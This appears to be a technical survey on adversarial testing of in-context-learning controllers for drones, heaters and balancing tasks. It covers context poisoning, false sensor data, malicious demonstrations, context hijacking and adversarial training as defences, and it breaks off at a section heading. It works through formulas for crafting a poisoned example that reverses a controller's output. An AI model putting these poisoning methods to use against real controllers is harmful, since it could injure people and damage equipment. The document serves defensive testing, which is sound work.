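# Adversarial testing of in-context learning in safety-critical control

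## How a model controls a system from examples in its context

A controller is the part of a machine or plant that reads measurements and decides what the motors, valves or heaters do next. Engineers normally settle its behaviour beforehand by deriving a rule from the physics or training a neural network on the task. Some newer controllers instead use a pretrained model that receives a description of the task, a few worked examples and a record of recent results as part of its input, and acts on what it can infer from them. This is called in-context learning. The model adapts to the task using material in its input, without any change to its weights, the numerical parameters set during training.

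Adversarial testing means attacking a system under controlled conditions to learn how it fails. In-context controllers need their own tests because their input contains both the current measurements and the material from which the model learns the task. An attacker who can alter that material can change what the controller learns while it is flying a drone or balancing a power grid, without access to the software or the weights. Such control is safety-critical because a failure can injure people or wreck equipment. There is little direct evidence on how in-context controllers behave under attack. Testers borrow from work on related systems, so it matters which kind of system a result comes from.

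### Learning without retraining

In the simplest case, the examples are rows in a table. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) defines the task as predicting a new row's label from a set of labelled rows, without updating the model's parameters. With different labelled rows, the same weights can give a different label for the same new row. Language models do something similar with text. Given five pairs of room temperature and heater setting, then a sixth temperature, a capable model will usually continue the pattern by giving a sixth setting.

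For control, Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey, write the controller as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t), \quad \theta \text{ fixed},$$

which is the probability of taking action $a_t$ at time $t$, given the observation $o_t$ and the context $C_t$, while the weights $\theta$ stay as they are. The observation is the query state: the current situation, such as the latest sensor readings, for which the model must choose an action. Context, in the broad sense, is everything the model reads before it acts, including the task description, feedback history, retrieved memory, messages and demonstrations. A demonstration is a worked example, usually a situation paired with an action or a label.

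Run and Ding also require the context to contain evidence that changes the model's later decisions, so a model that merely responds to a prompt does not qualify. Several of the language-model controllers below meet this condition only in part.

### The control loop

At each time step, the controller reads the sensors, and software around the model assembles the context. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a 2023 building-climate controller whose context held the control objective, selected pairs of states and actions, and the current readings. The model returned an action, such as a thermostat or fan setting. In controllers that also learn from feedback, the software then records the action and its result and includes that record in the context for the next step.

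Context has a maximum length, so some records have to be removed as new ones arrive. Controllers usually use a sliding window, in which each new record replaces the oldest. More elaborate systems summarise old records or retrieve those that resemble the present situation. Either way, part of the context is text or numbers that the controller recently helped to produce.

Testers distinguish closed-loop from open-loop tests. In a closed-loop test, each action changes the system and therefore the next input. In an open-loop test, the model responds to a fixed list of recorded situations and the tester scores its answers, so its actions don't affect later inputs. A slightly wrong push to a balancing pole barely lowers the score in an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the same push leaves the pole leaning a little further, which makes the next input a little less familiar, and the poor action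 is added to the record from which the controller learns.

*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) states that the model's response time sets a lower bound on how long the control loop takes to react, and limits how often the model can learn from feedback. The paper's design avoids this problem by having the model write a configuration once per request and leaving moment-to-moment control to a fast conventional controller.

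### Three kinds of system

A general language model needs no training for the particular system it controls. Its operators describe the task in words, add demonstrations if they have any, and feed results back as text. *LLM-Enabled In-Context Learning for Data Collection Scheduling in UAV-assisted Sensor Networks* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone scheduler of this type. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna managed a simulated wheat field for a 241-day season without demonstrations. The model filled four roles: one summarised the state of the crop, one proposed irrigation or fertiliser, one revised the amount, and one compared the outcome with what the others had expected and sent them its assessment. The system learned through this assessment. A season took 964 model calls. A fixed program checked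 every action against set limits before it reached the field. Such a program is a safeguard, meaning a check outside the controller that can block, change or escalate its action.

Other systems use a transformer, the network design behind language models, trained specifically to infer a control task from past interactions. Vintix II (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) has 928 million parameters and was trained on 209 tasks in ten domains, including driving, robot hands and building climate. It learned to predict the action an expert controller would have taken, given a query state and a shuffled list of past observations, actions and rewards from the same task. In use, it can start with an empty context and fill it as it goes, or work from a fixed set of expert demonstrations.

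A tabular foundation model is a network that is pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic tables and makes predictions from the labelled rows in its input. *TabQL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used one to choose actions. Each row contained a state, an action and an estimate of their value, which is the total reward expected from then on. The model predicted the value of every available action, and the controller took the action with the highest prediction, apart from some random exploration. The controller reached the maximum score on CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, and came close to the best possible on three grid worlds.

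In TabQL, those value estimates came from a conventional network that trained during a warm-up phase. On one grid world, switching to the tabular model after 3,000 steps left the controller with a mediocre policy from which it never recovered, even though the conventional network kept improving its labels. Switching after 5,000 steps or more reliably gave the best returns. Poor labels did this harm without an attacker, which shows how much such a controller depends on what its rows contain.

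The same type of model can also predict what a system will do next, leaving the choice of action to a separate planner. Lee, Takase and Farahat (2026), in *An Evaluation of Tabular Foundation Models as Training-Free World Models*, tested this by replaying recorded actions rather than running the model in closed loop. The model predicted 20 steps ahead, with each prediction fed back in as input for the next. On a simulated running robot, with 20 past transitions in the context, its mean squared error was 4.5, worse than the 1.9 that comes from assuming that nothing changes. With 500 transitions, the error fell to 0.25. Lee and colleagues think the likely cause is that a short window soon contains mostly the model's own predictions, so later predictions are based on earlier errors. Speed was also an obstacle, since a single prediction on another robot took about three seconds.

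### What in-context control achieves without an attacker

The clearest demonstration uses two classic balancing problems, the cartpole and the acrobot. A cartpole is a cart with a pole hinged to it, and the controller must push the cart to swing the pole up and hold it upright. An acrobot is a two-link arm with a motor only at the elbow. In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on simulated versions with varying masses and lengths, then gave it new versions without telling it their masses or lengths. The initial context was a short record of the system moving with no push applied. For the cartpole, this record was at most 50 steps, or 1.25 seconds. The context window then slid forward to include the transformer's own actions.

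At the longest context, the transformer stabilised up to 86% of cartpoles and 74% of acrobots drawn from its training ranges. A fixed controller designed for the average system stabilised 78% and 26%, so the transformer's gain on these cartpoles was modest. On these acrobots, an older type of sequence network matched or beat the transformer at every context length longer than one step. The transformer clearly beat the fixed controller on cartpoles lighter and shorter than any in training, none of which the fixed controller could stabilise.

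After long training, the transformer stabilised some systems with a single step of context, which is too little to identify three unknown parameters. Smith and colleagues conclude that it had memorised a default behaviour. A tester who plans to attack a controller through its context should first find out how much of the controller's skill depends on that context.

In *Learning Nonlinear Systems In-Context*, Jian, Dai and Yu (2026) used a model to help control real motors. Before the motion starts, the model predicts a feedforward signal, which is the torque current the motor will need to follow a target speed. An ordinary feedback controller corrects the remaining error. The context is one recording of the motor's speed and the matching recording of its current. The method is not purely in-context, because Jian and colleagues first fine-tuned one layer on a few motor examples, but the model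 then handled a motor that was not in its training data. The table gives the root-mean-square error in speed for a ramp-shaped target.

| Test | Tuned feedback controller alone | With physics-based feedforward | With in-context feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New load, brushless motor | 1.36 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| New load, stepper motor | 1.74 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| New motor | 1.91 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Motor driving a linear slide | 3.64 | 1.70 | 1.13 |

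The in-context model ties with the physics-based method in the first row, barely beats it in the third and is well ahead in the other two.

Language models have a more mixed record. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five of them, all from 2025 or earlier, keep a heated box at a changing target temperature for about six hours, making one decision a minute. The prompt contained instructions and readings but no demonstrations, so the experiment tests closed-loop control more than learning from examples. Qwen-3 14B stayed within 0.086 °C of the target on average. The two smallest models kept the fan running and the heater low, leaving the box several degrees too cold, although the prompt stated that the fan lowers the temperature.

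In the wheat simulation, Kaushik and colleagues found that their language-model system performed comparably to a reinforcement-learning agent (one trained by trial and error on a numerical reward) in the weather that agent had trained on. The language-model system did better when the climate, location and soil changed.

Robots are harder to control, mainly because they are fast. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published in July, estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models delivered 0.2 to 0.4. Direct control mostly failed even when the researchers paused the simulator between calls to compensate, and the best model completed 5.5% of robot-arm tasks. On the simpler control problems, most model generations did about equally well on their first attempts, but the newer models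 did better on later attempts, after seeing the results of earlier ones. That improvement is in-context learning from feedback. A newer test by Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, gives language models control of a simulated humanoid across ten household and industrial tasks.

### Why clean results are weak evidence about attack

All of these are clean tests, meaning that nobody was trying to make the controller fail. A clean score is an average over ordinary inputs. Let $L(C)$ be the harm that follows when the controller acts on context $C$, and let $B(C)$ be the set of contexts that an attacker could produce by altering $C$. The two kinds of test then estimate different quantities:

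$$\text{clean: } \mathbb{E}_C\,[L(C)] \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial: } \mathbb{E}_C\Big[\max_{C' \in B(C)} L(C')\Big]$$

The size of $B(C)$ depends on the attack budget, which limits what the attacker may change, by how much, how often, and with how many queries. A context that causes a crash but occurs by chance only once in a million runs barely changes the clean average, but an attacker who finds it and can reproduce it will use it every time.

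Training also favours average performance. Tabular foundation models learn by minimising expected error on labelled rows and a new row drawn from the same source, so the objective does not reward accuracy on rows chosen to mislead the model. The way results are reported can further obscure poor performance. Vintix II scored between 78% and 102% of expert performance on unseen tasks in driving, building energy, building climate and general control benchmarks when given demonstrations. Those figures are interquartile means, which discard the best and worst quarters of the results. This is a sensible way to compare training methods on noisy data, but it excludes the worst runs, which matter most for a safety case.

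Attacks on these controllers take two main forms. In context poisoning, the attacker alters, adds or selects material in the context so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. In false data injection, the attacker replaces sensor or telemetry values with false ones, often chosen to pass error checks. Either attack is adaptive if the attacker chooses or adjusts it using knowledge of the particular system and its defences.

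Controllers can also fail without an attacker, and a test has to distinguish these failures from the ones an attacker causes. Noise is random disturbance, so it isn't chosen to make the controller fail, but it can still determine whether the controller succeeds. When Smith and colleagues trained their transformer on noise-free examples, its success on cartpoles fell from 86% to 5%, because it had never seen how to recover from a small error. Training with noise fixed this, but the controller may still fail if an attacker chooses disturbances of the same size.

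Unfamiliar conditions are a separate cause of failure. On cartpoles heavier and longer than those in training, success was lower with the longest context than with shorter ones. Run and Ding describe a related problem, stale context, in which the plant changes and once-accurate records become misleading. The model may be unable to tell stale records from poisoned ones, but an attacker chooses poisoned records for their effect and can replace them when they stop working.

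A language-model controller can also make errors spontaneously. Østensen and colleagues print an exchange in which the operator pointed such a controller to the log of an earlier controller that had supposedly done well. The log, which nobody had tampered with, showed the heater off and the fan on throughout. When asked to warm the box by three degrees, the model suggested running the heater at about half power and keeping the fan on, while remarking that the fan would work against the heating.

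Adversarial tests often use three measures. A safety violation occurs when the physical system crosses a limit fixed before the test, such as a maximum temperature. Regret is how much less reward the controller earns than it would by always taking the best action. The attack success rate is the share of attacked trials that meet a stated success condition. It can only be interpreted alongside the clean failure rate, which is how often the controller fails without an attack. Even at its best, Smith and colleagues' controller failed to stabilise 14% of familiar cartpoles when not under attack. If an attack counted as successful whenever the pole fell, a 14% success rate would be no evidence that the attack had any effect.

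## Setting the hazard, the attacker and the clean baseline

An attack's success can only be judged against a stated harm. Before choosing attacks, the tester therefore names the physical loss to avoid, sets the limit that will count as a violation, lists every channel into the model's input, and states who can write to each channel, when, how much and with what knowledge. A tester who starts with an attack is likely to define success as whatever that attack achieves.

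### From a physical loss to a limit

The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published the guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with seven partners. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls a physical process, such as operating a dam or heating a building. In this guidance, "safety" means only physical safety, so the losses that count are deaths, injuries and damage to equipment, property or the environment.

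A controller's own score usually measures something other than the hazard. Emami and colleagues use a drone to collect readings from ground sensors and score it by lost data packets. A lost packet hurts nobody by itself, but it matters if it carried, say, the temperature reading that would have warned a fire crew. The tester has to spell out how packet loss could lead to harm.

In a constructed wildfire version of the drone's task, the loss to avoid is a crew overtaken by a fire. This becomes likely when the base has no recent reading from the sensors nearest the crew, so the limit could be that none of those sensors goes more than five steps without a successful collection. The number five should come from how fast the fire spreads and how long the crew needs to leave, not from what the controller normally manages. Two runs can each lose ten packets, and one can meet this limit while the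 other breaks it, if the first loses one packet from each of ten sensors and the second loses all ten from the sensor beside the crew.

A heater's hazard can be defined as a temperature limit, perhaps with a time attached, but a moving drone's hazard is easier to overlook. *From Prompts to Protection* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the scheduling method to steering and speed. Its proposed cost for choosing a path combines distance travelled, packet loss and the number of sensors with overfull queues. Its cost for choosing a speed combines queue overflows, failed transmissions and a small penalty for abrupt changes. Neither includes the distance to people, buildings or other aircraft, so an attacker could bring the drone dangerously close to a crew without increasing either cost.

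The tester should check the limit with something the attacker can't alter. A simulator can provide the true state of the system, but on real equipment the tester needs a separate instrument. The agencies likewise advise training staff to check an AI system's output against alternative sensors.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend setting thresholds for safe behaviour and for falling back to a system without AI. The fallback threshold must be well inside the hazard limit, because that system needs time to take over. The agencies advise that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. A scheduler that determines whether a fire warning arrives in time arguably makes such a decision, so its operator should settle whether a language model belongs in that role before paying for an attack test.

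### Who can write to the controller's input

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. The two capabilities that matter most here are query access, which lets the attacker send inputs to the model and see its answers, and resource control, which lets the attacker change material the model will read while working for someone else. An attacker with only query access can practise, but controlling a drone through its context requires resource control or some other way of writing into that drone's input.

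Vassilev and colleagues attribute many weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. The tester's list therefore has to include inputs that the designer regards as only data, such as a field for a sensor's name, where an attacker could insert instructions.

The table applies the list to a drone scheduler like the one Emami and colleagues built. The entries are illustrative, since neither drone paper specifies who can write to which parts of the system.

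| Channel | Who can write to it | When | Example of a budget | Knowledge the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | Operator; anyone controlling the software that assembles the input | Before flight, or whenever the software rebuilds the input | One changed rule | The task's goal and wording |
| Demonstrations | Operator; anyone who contributes to the stored examples | Before flight, or when the software picks new examples | One example in five | The example format; which sensors have bad channels |
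| Feedback log | The drone's software; indirectly, any sensor whose reports it uses | After each action | One sensor's reports | How reports become log entries |
| Memory | The model, through its own summaries; anyone who can edit the store | Between steps, or between flights | One stored entry | Which entries the software retrieves |
| Sensor data | Each ground sensor; an intruder on an unprotected radio link | Every step | One sensor, within its normal range | Normal values and any error checks |
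| Messages | Operators, other drones, outside services | Any time | One message per flight | Which senders the model trusts |
| Timing | Anyone who can jam or overload the link | Any step | A one-second delay on three steps | The deadline for a decision |

Some systems need more rows. For example, NRT-Bench, a benchmark for teams of language-model operators, has four message channels, and an attacker may be able to write to only one of them.

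Which rows an attacker can attack depends on where they gain a foothold. When the drone contacts a ground sensor, the sensor sends its readings, queue length and channel condition. In the later design by Emami and colleagues, the system computes feedback from transmission acknowledgements, queue reports and other telemetry, then adds a summary to the next input. An attacker who captures a sensor can therefore falsify the current state and help poison the feedback, but has no obvious way to change the task description.

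An intruder on the edge server, the nearby computer that runs the model, could probably write to every row. But that intruder could also replace the model's answer directly, so poisoning the context would gain them little except a log that looks normal. Tests of in-context learning are therefore most informative for attackers with less access, such as someone who can submit one stored example.

A foothold is more plausible in some installations than in others. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision, covers common threats and typical weaknesses of such equipment, which helps fill in the "who can write" column. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports a US government warning that hackers were searching for internet-exposed Siemens programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps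 and monitor processes. The reported activity was reconnaissance and the development of attack tools. An attacker who took over such a device could falsify readings before they reached any model.

Network design can block some attack routes. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer arrangements that push data out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system standing access to the plant. This suits a model that only gives advice, but a controller has to send commands back. Such arrangements also don't stop false readings from reaching the model.

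The last column needs care because the usual labels were made for attacks on trained models. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box in between. With an in-context controller, an attacker can know the context without knowing the model, or the reverse. An outsider may know nothing about the weights of a commercial model and still know the drone's task description word for word, because the manufacturer printed it in a manual. The label "black-box" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge, so the tester should record each separately, along with how many practice queries the attacker gets and whether the attacker knows the defences. Vassilev and colleagues recommend white-box tests because they examine the worst case, and that reason applies to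 the context as much as to the weights.

In that taxonomy, "data poisoning" means tampering with training data. Vassilev and colleagues put most changes to what a deployed model reads under indirect prompt injection, including the poisoning of databases from which it retrieves documents. A plan to test for "poisoning" may therefore include no attacks on the context. The categories are under revision. In November, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor that focuses on agentic systems, Hamin's (2026) *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and is taking comments until 18 December.

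Interpreting the budget in the timing row requires a clean measurement of the model's response time. Emami and colleagues report that the model takes 0.3 to 0.7 milliseconds per decision, but they also report that a run of 30 steps takes about 20 seconds, or roughly 0.67 seconds a step. The first figure may be in the wrong unit. The unit matters because a one-second delay would be 2,000 times a normal response of half a millisecond, but only twice a normal response of half a second.

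### The drone study, worked through

In the first drone study, Emami and colleagues simulated 10 ground sensors, placed at random in a 100-by-100-metre square, over 20 time steps. Each sensor stores its readings in a queue with a depth of 40. At each step, the language model (GPT-4o-mini in the main runs) reads the queue lengths and channel conditions and chooses a sensor to collect from. On some steps, mostly early in the run, the program picks a sensor at random instead, to give the scheduler varied experience.

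Packets can go missing in two ways. A sensor with a bad channel may transmit and fail, or a sensor may overflow while the drone is busy elsewhere. For $N$ sensors, the cost at time $t$ is

$$c(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big[f_j(t) + g_j(t)\big],$$

where $f_j(t) = 1$ if sensor $j$ transmits at time $t$ and its channel gain $\gamma_j$ is at or below a threshold $\gamma_{th}$, and $g_j(t) = 1$ if its queue $q_j(t)$ exceeds the depth $D = 40$ and it does not transmit. Otherwise each term is zero. This version corrects a slip. Emami and colleagues print both terms as evaluated at the moment when sensor $j$ transmits, and at that moment the overflow term is always zero.

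The cost counts the sensors whose queues are too long, so a queue of 41 and a queue of 80 each add one. With 10 sensors, the cost can't exceed 10 per step, or 200 per run.

In a constructed case with three sensors, X has a good channel and a queue of 20, Y has a good channel and a queue of 41, and Z has a bad channel and a queue of 10.

| Sensor chosen | Failed transmission | Overflow elsewhere | Cost |
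|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 (at Y) | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 1 (at Y) | 2 |

Y is the right choice. The attacker in the study adds a malicious demonstration in which the drone prioritizes a sensor with a bad channel. If the model follows that pattern here, it chooses Z, and the cost rises from 0 to 2. The answer looks normal because Z is a real sensor that the drone has to visit at some point.

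An attack in another row of the table can cause the same damage. Suppose an attacker has captured Z, which now reports a good channel and a queue of 60. The scheduler chooses Z because it has learned the task correctly and relies on the report. The true cost is again 2. A tester who computed the cost from the reported values would get 1, because Z's transmission succeeded according to those values. The results would omit half of the harm, which is the practical reason for scoring from the true state.

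### How much the study supports

The headline result is a reduction of about 56% in cumulative packet loss, measured without an attack. It compares the scheduler with a single baseline, Maximum Channel Gain, which always favours the sensor with the strongest channel and ignores the queues. That baseline is easy to beat because the cost function penalises overflows. In the three-sensor case, it would choose X over Y even if X's signal was only slightly stronger. The baseline also runs through the language model, so the study never compares the model with an ordinary program.

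The text reports that performance degrades significantly in the attacked runs but gives no figure, so the attacked scheduler could be better or worse than the baseline. If the baseline loses 100 packets, the clean scheduler loses about 44. An attacked scheduler that lost 60 would be about a third worse than the clean one but still better than the baseline, while one that lost 120 would be worse than having no scheduler of this kind.

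The study tests only one type of attack, using an example that both shows a bad choice and contains an instruction to prefer bad channels. Elsewhere, Emami and colleagues describe the attack as a change to the task description. The model may have learned from the example or just obeyed the instruction, and we can't tell which from this study. Two more runs would separate these explanations, one with only the bad choice and one with only the instruction.

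There is also no explanation of how the attacker gets the example into the drone's input. The attacker can query the model through an external interface but has no access to its internals. A query from the attacker's own session would normally return a bad schedule to the attacker without changing the drone's schedule. To reach the drone, the attacker needs a further weakness, such as a shared example library or an unprotected link to the edge server, and the likelihood of the attack depends on that weakness.

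The study calls the attack a jailbreak, a term Vassilev and colleagues use for a direct prompting attack that gets around restrictions on a model's output. Here every possible output is an ordinary sensor choice, so a filter for forbidden content would catch nothing. "Context poisoning" fits better, and it points to the defence that matters, control over who can add examples.

The later paper doesn't fill these gaps. According to its abstract, the method mitigates potential jailbreaking, but in the experiment the attack again substantially degrades performance, and the text gives no figure. Emami and colleagues describe a rule-based filter that limits the model to permitted actions, but a filter that only checks for valid sensors would let the model choose Z. They also propose a memory that keeps recent actions and a running summary of lessons from the mission. This might steady the controller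 on long flights but would add another row to the table. They leave stronger defences against attack to future work.

The study gives direct evidence that false material in the context can worsen an in-context scheduler's performance in simulation. It doesn't establish how much worse the performance gets, how easily an attacker could cause this, or whether the same example would mislead current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini.

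### Baselines that isolate the cause

A rise in packet loss during an attacked run has several possible causes, and each comparison rules out one. The most basic comparison runs the same controller without the attack, with exactly the same model version, sensor positions, incoming data and random picks. In this design, changes to the context cannot affect the random picks. Suppose that 8 of 20 steps are random and the attack adds 12 lost packets. That is 0.6 extra lost packets per step, but 1.0 per decision the model made. A longer mission with fewer random picks could lose more packets per step than the 0.6 average suggests.

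The next comparison is a fixed-rule scheduler, an ordinary program that, for instance, picks the longest queue among sensors with good channels. In the three-sensor case it chooses Y at a cost of 0. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before adopting AI, and this baseline gives them a measured comparison. It also helps set the fallback threshold, because the operator would be better off switching to the fixed rule once the attacked controller does worse than it on the same readings.

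Testers should also run the attack against the fixed rule. The rule doesn't use demonstrations, so the malicious example leaves its cost at 0, and the in-context scheduler's extra cost of 2 comes from a weakness the rule doesn't have. If captured sensor Z falsely reports a good channel and a queue of 60, the rule also selects Z and incurs the same cost of 2. In that case the in-context scheduler is no worse than the program it would replace, and the remedy is to protect the sensor reports.

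The tester also compares the attack with random corruption of equal size, to find out whether the attacker's choice of false material matters or any damage to the context would have had the same effect. For this comparison, the tester replaces the malicious demonstration with one of the same length and format, in the same position, that favours a randomly chosen sensor. The table gives the resulting costs in the three-sensor case, assuming for simplicity that the model always follows the altered example.

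| Run | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Same controller, unattacked | 0 |
| Fixed rule, same malicious demonstration present | 0 |
| Same controller, random corruption | (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1 |
| Same controller, malicious demonstration | 2 |

A carelessly wrong example would have done half of this damage, so only the other half reflects the attacker's skill. If the random example had also caused damage of 2, the result would show that the controller is fragile, and better quality checks on examples might help more than security measures.

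Real models may not follow examples so faithfully. Emami and colleagues cite a finding by Min and colleagues that replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones barely changed performance, apparently because the models relied more on the format of the examples than on their correctness. If that held for the scheduler, random corruption would do almost no harm, and nearly all the harm from a malicious demonstration would come from its design or from the instruction inside it. The random baseline would test whether this holds for control tasks and current models.

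Running the clean controller without its demonstrations is also worthwhile. The drone's task description already includes an instruction to prefer good channels and long queues, so the model may do equally well without examples, though a false example might still mislead it.

Clean runs should cover the conditions in which the operator means to use the controller, because outside that range the tester can't distinguish the effects of an attack from ordinary failure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for NIST guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, gives the example of a monitoring system that resists adversarial input and watches for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity". For the drone, that region might be ten sensors, a certain rate of incoming data and a certain share of bad channels. With thirty sensors and one visit per step, even the best possible schedule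 may lose data to overflow. The tester can compute that schedule in simulation, with full knowledge of what will arrive, and subtract its unavoidable losses from the controller's losses to get the regret.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on dedicated test infrastructure, then moving to more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then to production. The clean baseline has to be measured again at each stage, since radio noise and slower responses can raise packet loss without any attacker. Vassilev and colleagues observe that results on defences against such attacks routinely can't be compared because papers use different assumptions and methods. To interpret a figure for the drone's extra packet loss, another tester would need the attacker's row in the table and the losses in the matching clean runs.

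## Attacks on the examples and stored memory

A malicious demonstration worsened the drone scheduler's choices, but no one could trace how because the scheduler's language model was too large and too closed. The mechanism is easier to see in a small model that learns to fit a line to the examples in its input.

### How one example moves a prediction

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied models of this kind. Each example pairs an input $x_i$, which is a list of numbers, with a label $y_i$. A hidden rule $w$ connects them, so that $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The model has to work out the rule from $M$ examples and apply it to a new input, the query $x_q$. The simplest version is a one-layer linear transformer, a stripped-down transformer whose prediction after training is

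$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^\top W x_q,$$

where the matrix $W$ comes from training and stays fixed.

One step of gradient descent would give the same answer. Gradient descent starts from a guess at the rule and moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the starting guess is $w = 0$ and the error is squared, that direction is $\sum_i y_i x_i$. The matrix $W$ adjusts the size and direction of the step.

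Each example adds its own term to the sum, and nothing caps a term or discards one that disagrees with the rest. Suppose an attacker replaces the first example with $(x_{adv}, y_{adv})$ and wants the model to predict $y_{bad}$. The label that achieves this is

$$y_{adv} = \frac{M\,y_{bad} - \sum_{i=2}^{M} y_i\, x_i^\top W x_q}{x_{adv}^\top W x_q}.$$

Anwar and colleagues prove that for any target prediction, there is a label that produces it, whichever example the attacker replaces and however long the model has trained. The only exceptions have probability zero, such as an input that makes the denominator in the formula for the label zero. The attacker can also fix any nonzero label and solve for the input, so either the input or the label can look typical. The theorem doesn't guarantee that both will, and it assumes that the attacker knows the weights, the other examples and the query.

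In a constructed case, a heating controller has ten identical examples in which the room is one degree too cold ($x = 1$) and the right output is two units of heat ($y = 2$). It multiplies the query by the mean of $xy$ over the examples, so for a room one degree too cold it predicts 2. An attacker can make it predict −3, which means cooling a cold room, by changing one label to $10 \times (-3) - 18 = -48$, where 18 is the sum of the other nine labels.

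In this case the attacker doesn't need to know the query. The false example changes the slope of the rule from 2 to −3, so every later prediction has the wrong sign. This matters because someone who plants a false demonstration before a flight rarely knows which situations the drone will meet.

A heater with a maximum output of five units could not produce the label −48, so a simple range check would reject that label. The table shows what the attacker can do if $x$ and $y$ must both lie between −5 and 5.

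| Change to the ten examples | Prediction at query 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| One label set to −48 (outside the limits) | −3 |
| One label set to −5 | 1.3 |
| One input set to −5 | 0.8 |
| One input set to 5 and its label to −5 | −0.7 |
| Three labels set to −5 | −0.1 |

By changing only one label, the attacker can now weaken the heating but not reverse it. Changing the input and label together does reverse it. The altered example passes both range checks, although it recommends full cooling for a room five degrees too cold. A claim that one poisoned example reversed a controller's output is therefore hard to interpret unless the test states its plausibility limits: the range of each value, which combinations of values count as physically possible, and how many examples may change.

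### Larger transformers and adversarial training

Real controllers use deeper models, which don't follow this formula. Anwar and colleagues also trained and attacked GPT-2-style transformers, mostly with eight layers. The task was of the same kind, with 40 examples and 20 numbers in each input. They searched for harmful examples using the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the context would shift the prediction. Changing the input of one example was enough to bring the prediction very close to the attacker's target. Attacks that changed only labels generally had to alter several examples, so these models were harder to hijack through labels than the linear one.

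The researchers then tried adversarial training, in which the model trains on contexts attacked in this way. Training against three altered examples also gave significant protection against seven, especially when the attacker could change inputs. Adversarially training a finished model worked about as well as doing so from the start. The protection was partly specific to the attack, since a model trained on altered inputs improved only modestly against altered labels. Training on altered labels reduced accuracy on clean contexts somewhat more than training on altered inputs, which reduced it very little. The results are encouraging, but they come from noise-free linear regression, which is much simpler than any control task in the earlier sections.

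A longer context helps only if the number of examples the attacker can alter stays the same. In the heating case, one label of −5 among 100 examples lowers the prediction from 2 to 1.93, but ten such labels lower it to 1.3, the same as one among ten examples did. Anwar and colleagues likewise found that, in their larger models, longer contexts reduced the damage from a fixed number of altered examples but made almost no difference when the altered share was fixed. Tests of a controller with a sliding window should therefore set the attacker's budget as a share of the examples, because a captured sensor that supplies a tenth of the records will supply about a tenth of those in the window, however long it is.

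Attacks transferred well between small transformers with three or six layers, but larger ones often resisted attacks designed for another model, even one that differed only in the random seed used for training. Examples computed from the formula for the linear transformer made the GPT-2-style models less accurate but did not bring their predictions to the target. An attacker who practises on a similar model may therefore disrupt a controller but fail to steer it. The failure of an attack designed for another model is weak evidence of safety, because an attack designed for the actual model might succeed.

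### True examples that mislead

An attacker may not need false examples. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) analyses a task in which the model must decide on which side of a boundary a point lies. The attacker fills the context with copies of the point from the other class that is closest to the query. Every label is correct, but the examples all suggest the wrong answer for the query.

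The analysis treats a trained linear transformer with $L$ layers as $L$ steps of gradient descent. For a model trained on contexts of $n$ examples and then given $N$ hijacking examples with $d$ numbers each, the error rate is at most

$$c_1 - c_2\left(1 - \tilde{\Theta}\!\left(\frac{Nd}{nL}\right)\right)^{L}.$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants, and $\tilde{\Theta}$ hides constant and logarithmic factors. The bound rises with more hijacking examples. It falls with more layers or longer training contexts because such models learn to take smaller steps, so a few misleading examples change their predictions less. In experiments with trained linear transformers, enough hijacking examples reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, but deeper models and those trained on longer contexts withstood more of them.

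The formula also suggests that adding layers soon brings little further benefit. If the hidden factors equal one and $Nd/n$ is one half, the term raised to the power $L$ is 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two and 0.60 with eight, and it never exceeds 0.61.

Li and colleagues saw a similar trend in old language models. The 12-layer GPT-2 named basketball as the tennis player Rafael Nadal's best sport because of two repetitions of a true statement that he is bad at basketball. The same error took eight repetitions in the 24-layer version and eleven in the 36-layer version. These versions also differ in width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

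Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent gain from adding layers. Their attacker had a much larger budget, since it could choose arbitrary values, and the training tasks also differed. In the classification study, the hidden rules clustered around a common direction, so the model had memorised a default that was usually right, and small steps kept it close to that default. The regression study had no such default. A deeper model may therefore resist bad context because it has a sound default, so testers can't count on depth to protect a controller that relies on its context to learn the task.

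### Changed labels and rows aimed at one query

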